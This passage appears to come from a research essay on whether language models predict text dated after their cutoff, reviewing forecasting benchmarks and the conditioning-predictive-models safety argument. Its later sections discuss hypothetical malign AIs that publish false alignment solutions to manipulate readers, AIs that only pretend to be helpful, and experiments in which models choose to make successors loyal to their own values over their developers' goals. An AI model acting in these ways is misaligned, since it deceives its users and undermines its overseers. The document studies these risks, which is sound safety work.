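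A model could fail this test without deliberately using forbidden knowledge, for instance by treating the forecast date as the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second version in which the two dates were the same, and the models failed that too. This version has a different weakness, because a model may legitimately know more about the economy of 2008 than about that of 2030. In at least one case, though, a model plainly used knowledge of later events. Qwen3, asked to answer as a forecaster in August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

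#### Why a worse score would not prove ignorance

A model that seems to follow an instruction to ignore later events may only be imitating ignorance of them. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Memorization Problem*. Researchers want the forecast the model would have made if its training had stopped at the earlier date, but they see only the output of a model trained on later data as well. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from ignorance or an imitation of it. Without further assumptions, researchers therefore can't learn anything from the output about the forecast they want.

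They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. When only the system prompt contained the instruction, the model's answers about whether growth exceeded 2.5 percent were right for 97.6 percent of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of the later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69 percent of the rest. This result could reflect partial forgetting or partial pretence. The model was right for only 40 percent of the quarters after its actual cutoff, but there were only about five of them.

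The result applies to models that have already learned the outcomes. Models trained only on text from before a historical date avoid the problem, as long as no later text has leaked into their training data.

### What a pretended past can show about later dates

A model that can't imitate an earlier cutoff may still be able to predict text from after its real one. Forecasting as if it were 2018 requires suppressing facts that the model's parameters contain, whereas writing a page from 2029 requires guessing facts that they don't. Similarly, a historian who can't help seeing 2008 as the start of a crisis may still make sensible forecasts for 2030. A model could also suppress its knowledge perfectly and still treat every page dated 2029 as fiction.

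In both tasks, the date in the prompt has to outweigh associations from training. A model that mentions COVID-19 in a 2019 forecast might, for the same reason, put the politicians of 2026 on a page dated 2029. But those associations are probably easier to outweigh for later dates, since the training data has no record of who held office in 2029. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is also different from giving it a dated document, and most of these tests used fine-tuned models. So failure on past dates is a reason to doubt that models follow dates well, but only weak evidence about whether they predict later text.

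To check their method, Eliseev and Seleznev also had the models make forecasts dated as late as 2035 from five fixed sets of statistics, allowing them to use all knowledge up to August 2025. The forecasts changed little from one date to another, with some exceptions, such as Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the month. Eliseev and Seleznev mention that a model might react to years that are common in science fiction, though they call the example highly artificial, and the generally stable forecasts show little sign of such an effect. We can't tell from this stability whether the models accepted 2035 as a real date and had no particular expectations for it, or ignored the year and used only the statistics.

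Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o sets of about nine *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines, each set from a single day, and asked when they had appeared. For headlines from before GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, the model named the right year 98.5 percent of the time, and its average error was 9.5 days. For headlines from after the cutoff, it named the right year 28.8 percent of the time, and its average error was 415 days.

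The average signed and absolute differences for the later headlines were almost equal, so nearly all the errors went in one direction. The model almost certainly dated the headlines too early. The later set ran from October 2023 to February 2025, with a midpoint of June 2024, and 415 days before that is spring 2023. GPT-4o tended to place real later news in a period covered by its training data. A person who saw nine unfamiliar headlines at once might instead have concluded that the headlines were newer than anything they had read.

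This test comes closer to directly measuring the weight on later written dates than any test with a pretended past, and its result counts against the view that a model readily recognises later text. But GPT-4o is fine-tuned, and its developer may have trained it to stay within its stated cutoff. Many headlines also contain little that is new. The model still named the right month for 20.7 percent of the later days, about what it would score if it could date everything from the first three and a half months after its stated cutoff and nothing from later.

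### Forecasts on questions that were still open

Backtests are easy to spoil, so the best evidence comes from questions that nobody could answer when the model made its forecast. The largest such test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions come from prediction markets or from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that using unresolved questions removes the risk that the outcomes were in the training data. ForecastBench compares models partly with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

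In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, but they did so earlier. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on the database questions.

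Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical extrapolation, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Another problem is that the systems receive the current market price with each market question, so a system with no forecasting ability could score very well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than that price. After a correction for the number of forecasters, none had clearly beaten it, though a Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest.

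Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time, so its results do not depend on an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
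|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still held the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier results, questioned claims of parity because they rested on backtests, a weakness the 2026 results do not have. Alexander concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

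### What this accuracy says about later text

All these systems answer direct questions, so their success doesn't establish how the underlying models would continue a page dated 2029, but it is some evidence of how they use later text that they are given. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a typical AI forecaster as a frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The news is usually from after the models' cutoffs. A system that dismissed it as satire would be months out of date and would be unlikely to keep up with professionals who read the news every day.

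So these models can use later news as evidence when a program presents it as search results. They don't have to treat the news as real to do this, since Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly even while treating its search results as satire. On market questions, it could also achieve most of its accuracy by keeping its forecast close to the market price.

To link forecast accuracy to the question about later text, researchers could ask one open base model for a probability on each of several hundred unsettled questions, and also sample pages from it dated after the event. If both methods reflect the same underlying forecast, the sampled rate minus the stated probability is (1 − w) × (g − f), the error from the invented example. Sampled rates that were too high for events that fiction reports too often, such as wars and cures, would suggest that the model gives weight to fiction. Rates that were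 too low for ordinary changes that a counterfactual present would miss, such as higher prices and new ministers, would suggest that it gives weight to text from that present. Close agreement for both kinds of event would be the first good evidence that a base model gives most of its weight to authentic later text.

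## Whether predicting the present or the future is safer

If a base model assigned most of its probability to authentic text from after its cutoff, it might write the alignment research of 2050 now, in time to make AI systems built before then safer. Alignment researchers took up the question because of this possibility. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considered a similar use, in which a model simulates a superhuman alignment researcher.

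Hubinger and colleagues compare this with asking for research from a counterfactual present. They are "generally agnostic" about which target is better, both for safety and for getting useful work from a model.

### The dangers of later text

By 2050, AI systems may write much of the text online, and some of them may be powerful and pursue aims harmful to people. A model that predicts text from 2050 well would also predict what these systems publish. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about text designed to manipulate its readers. For example, a malign system could publish a false solution to the alignment problem so that people who query a predictive model years earlier will receive it and act on it.

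The predictive model could cause this harm without being superintelligent and without any text by a malign AI in its training data. It only has to account for the possibility that malign AIs exist and predict reasonably well what they would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting that researcher's advice would be very unwise, even though the researcher isn't superintelligent.

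Asking a model for excellent work makes it more likely to predict text by an AI author. In 1990, a very strong chess game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write an article titled "The future of AI", and the output ended with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked about the author at the start instead, the model generated the name "Sophia". The model may have recognised its own prose as typical of an AI, though OpenAI's fine-tuning may also have trained it to call itself one.

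Predicting text from 2050 is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist then, but the more likely they are, the more people need the help and the more dangerous the predictions become. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the plan reduces the overall risk only if users can steer the model away from malign authors.

Predictions about the future can also influence what happens. If investors act on a model's forecast that a share price will fall, their selling can make it fall. A model that took this effect into account might produce self-fulfilling forecasts, whether or not the results are good. A model's output can't affect events before its release, so this problem is smaller when the model predicts a counterfactual present set at the cutoff.

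### The dangers of an altered present

A model that predicts only an altered present is limited to what someone could plausibly write now, even if the model could write something better. A user who wants a better paper can add evidence to the prompt that the paper is correct, but this evidence makes the prompt very improbable as a description of the present.

The model then has to infer what caused such a prompt, and the most likely cause may be strange. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a malign superintelligence that already exists in secret and has tricked everyone into accepting the paper.

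A short formula shows when the strange cause wins. Let h be the probability that the text came about without a malign AI. Let m be the probability that a malign AI able to write it exists by the date in the prompt, and a the chance that such an AI would publish it. Then

P(malign author | prompt) = m × a / (m × a + h).

Hubinger and colleagues consider the worst case, in which a superintelligence knows what people will put in their prompts and arranges the world to match, so that a is close to 1. A prompt then probably comes from a malign AI if h is smaller than m. If the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance to such an AI already existing, any prompt with a probability below one in 10,000 is unsafe.

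Users can lower the probability that the model assigns to somebody building a malign AI later, for instance with a prompt describing a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips. But no such prompt rules out a malign AI that already exists, since it could have faked the reports of the disaster. The model might also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulated world, and a prompt can't rule that out either.

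Hubinger and colleagues also raise a milder possibility, that a model reading an unusually good alignment paper from the present might infer that alignment research is further along in the predicted world than in the real one. An ordinary researcher in that world could have written the paper. The probability of such a world limits how improbable the prompt can be, and so how strange an explanation the model needs.

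### One paper with two dates

Suppose a prompt contains the title and abstract of a paper that solves a hard alignment problem, followed by reports from other researchers who have checked the solution. Including the reports rules out papers that only claim to solve the problem. The model's data ends on 30 June 2026, and the user first dates the paper to that day, then to 30 June 2051. The probabilities below are invented.

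With the 2026 date, the model has to suppose one of three things about the author:

- The author made a discovery that nothing in the training data foreshadowed (1 in 100,000).
- The author is an ordinary researcher in a world where the field is further along (1 in 10,000).
- The author is a hidden malign AI. If the chance that one exists is 1 in 10,000 and it would publish such a paper one time in ten, this also has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

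The malign AI's share is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Without the milder explanation it would be half.

With the 2051 date, the author's identity depends on how the model treats later dates. If it treats the date as genuine, the author can build on 25 years of research that doesn't exist yet, and may have been a child in 2026. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people, or AI systems they can trust, have written such a paper by 2051. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that a malign AI exists by then, and that it would again publish the paper one time in ten. The probability that the malign AI wrote the paper is then 2 in 12, or about 17 percent.

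If the model predicts only an altered present, the author is again someone in 2026, most likely a novelist. The text would probably be harmless but contain no solution.

| Assumptions about 2051 | Paper without a malign AI | Malign AI exists | Malign AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 2% | Under 1% |
| As in the example | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Pessimistic | 1% | 50% | 83% |

A later date therefore makes the paper itself far less surprising, but it makes a malign author less likely only if the chance that people solve the problem grows faster than the chance that a malign AI is publishing. Nobody knows these probabilities, so it is reasonable to stay agnostic. The model's predictions also depend on its own estimates of them, which may differ from the user's.

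The share of malign authors also matters for anyone who samples many texts. If each sample independently has a probability p of imitating a malign AI, the first one will appear after about 1/p samples on average, or about 12 papers if p is 8 percent.

Dividing the work into short steps does not help if the user feeds each result into the next prompt. A year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so a prompt that presents a model's earlier output as today's research becomes less probable with every round. Hubinger and colleagues prefer many separate requests for modest pieces of work. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. If the model can't solve the problem, a prompt written to introduce a full solution won't produce one, but it will still make an AI author more likely.

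### Filtering the data instead of writing a stranger prompt

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest making an altered present less strange by removing the training data that makes it implausible. For the paper dated June 2026, a developer could delete every document that describes the problem as unsolved. The model would then be less likely to treat a solution as improbable or to attribute it to a hidden AI.

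The risk is that the model learns to predict what the filter removes. Someone who finds no crime reports in a town's newspaper archive might conclude that the town had no crime, or that somebody had removed the reports. A reader who concludes that the reports were removed changes their expectations of the archive but not their beliefs about the town. Similarly, a model that concluded that text about alignment research had been removed would still treat the problem as unsolved but avoid writing that it is.

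Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since tested filtering for a related purpose in a large experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the data said about AI. They then gave the base models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor system loyal to the model's own values instead of its developers' goals. In each prompt, they told the model that it was an AI.

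| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote no synthetic documents for the held-out questions, so the low rate in the last row shows that the effect of the well-behaved examples generalised. The filter removed about 9 percent of the pre-training documents and had a clear effect, but adding good examples worked much better. These results are evidence that changing the data can change which AI a model predicts. They don't show whether the filtered model had a different picture of the world or had just learned fewer associations between AI and bad behaviour, so the worry about predicting the filter is still untested.

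Adding documents also conflicts with the plan to predict only human authors. Tice and colleagues used other language models to generate nearly 15 million documents, so their best result came from adding AI-written text to the data.

### AI-written text since 2023

When Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in early 2023, a model that predicted the present mostly predicted human authors. But by August 2026, about 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay, Pan and colleagues based these estimates on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for their AI detectors' errors.

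*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33 percent for pages only in English. Pew reported the share that one detector flagged, without correcting for what the detector missed, and the two studies may also use different thresholds for how much AI editing counts. The estimates differ threefold, so neither is precise.

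Pew's figure for newer pages is more relevant, because a model given a prompt dated at the cutoff has to predict newly written text. More than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of AI authorship. A model that predicts the present accurately should therefore already assign a substantial probability to new web text being written by AI.

The share varies between sources. Visokay and colleagues estimated 29.5 percent for .com pages but only about 6 percent for .edu and .gov pages. They estimated 11.6 percent for sites that many other important sites link to and 27.5 percent for the least connected ones. A model is therefore more likely to predict a human author when the prompt imitates a university's website than when it imitates a small company's.

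The best estimate of how much newspaper text is AI-generated comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector classified 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample checked by hand, only 4 percent of the articles disclosed the use of AI. A model trained on such articles can learn that a journalist's byline doesn't guarantee a human author.

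Most of this text is probably harmless. People use chatbots to write advertisements and local news, and a model that imitates the results is unlikely to manipulate anyone. The danger is greater when a prompt demands exceptional work, for the same reason as in the chess example. An AI author is a much more plausible explanation for the paper dated June 2026 than for the same paper dated June 2022. An AI author isn't necessarily malicious, but the user now depends on what kind of AI the model predicts. Predicting the present is still probably safer than predicting 2050 in this respect, though by a smaller margin than in 2023.

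#### Removing AI text from the data

Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns that the data collection process never picks up any. Hubinger and colleagues list this as a possible solution but point out that it fails if any AI text gets through. Suppose 24 percent of pages contain AI text and a filter removes 95 percent of those pages and no others. About 1.6 percent of the remaining pages would still contain AI text, or 16 million in every billion. Real filters may do much worse. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested found only 15 percent of the AI text in languages other than English.

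Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a malign AI could persuade people to write its message. The model would then correctly predict a human author and still pass on that message.

A developer could instead train only on text from before AI systems wrote much of it. This lowers m, the probability of a hidden malign AI, to whatever a reader of that period's text would have assigned. The talkie model from Levine and colleagues is an extreme example. But later text can leak into such data, as it did into talkie's, and Luo and colleagues warn that their test can't rule out leaks. Text from before an early cutoff also contains little or nothing about modern AI, so a model trained on it would be of limited use for alignment research. A 2021 cutoff would be a better compromise, but it would exclude several years of data, including most of what researchers have written about current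 language models.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. The models most people use have also been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether such a model still predicts text given some condition or has become something else. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people prefer.

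The hypothesis has some mathematical support. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's output moves away from what the pre-trained model would produce. If p(x) is the pre-trained model's probability for a text x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as the evidence. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes a text about 22,000 times as probable relative to the others. A reward that is hard to earn therefore raises the same problem as an improbable prompt. If only an AI would write the highest-scoring replies, training moves the model towards predicting an AI.

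The reward also doesn't determine which AI that is. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A user can read a prompt and think about who might have written it, but nobody can read the condition that a reward has imposed. One critic of the plan replied that prompts are hardly better in practice, because users try many of them and keep whichever works.

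If the hypothesis is false, training may have turned the model into an agent that pursues its own goals. For example, training could keep the parts of the model that predict how a person plans, but repurpose them to choose the model's own actions. Choosing whether to have the model predict the present or the future would then offer little protection, because an agent could pursue its goals whatever date the prompt contains.

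In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalls estimates from early 2024 of the chance that each of three problems would be catastrophic:

| Source of the problem | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pre-training alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% |
| Rewarding outcomes of long tasks that influence the world selects misaligned agents | 20–25% |

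Hubinger has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5 percent. The second problem is closest to the argument about authors, because a persona is a character that the pre-trained model can already predict, and the reward selects one. The third problem had the highest estimate, and thinking of the model as a predictor is least useful for it.

Experiments could show how much pre-training still matters after reinforcement learning, but the available evidence covers only lighter training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. After this training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the model pre-trained on unfiltered data. They did not test training that rewards the outcomes of long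 tasks, which could weaken the influence of pre-training much more.
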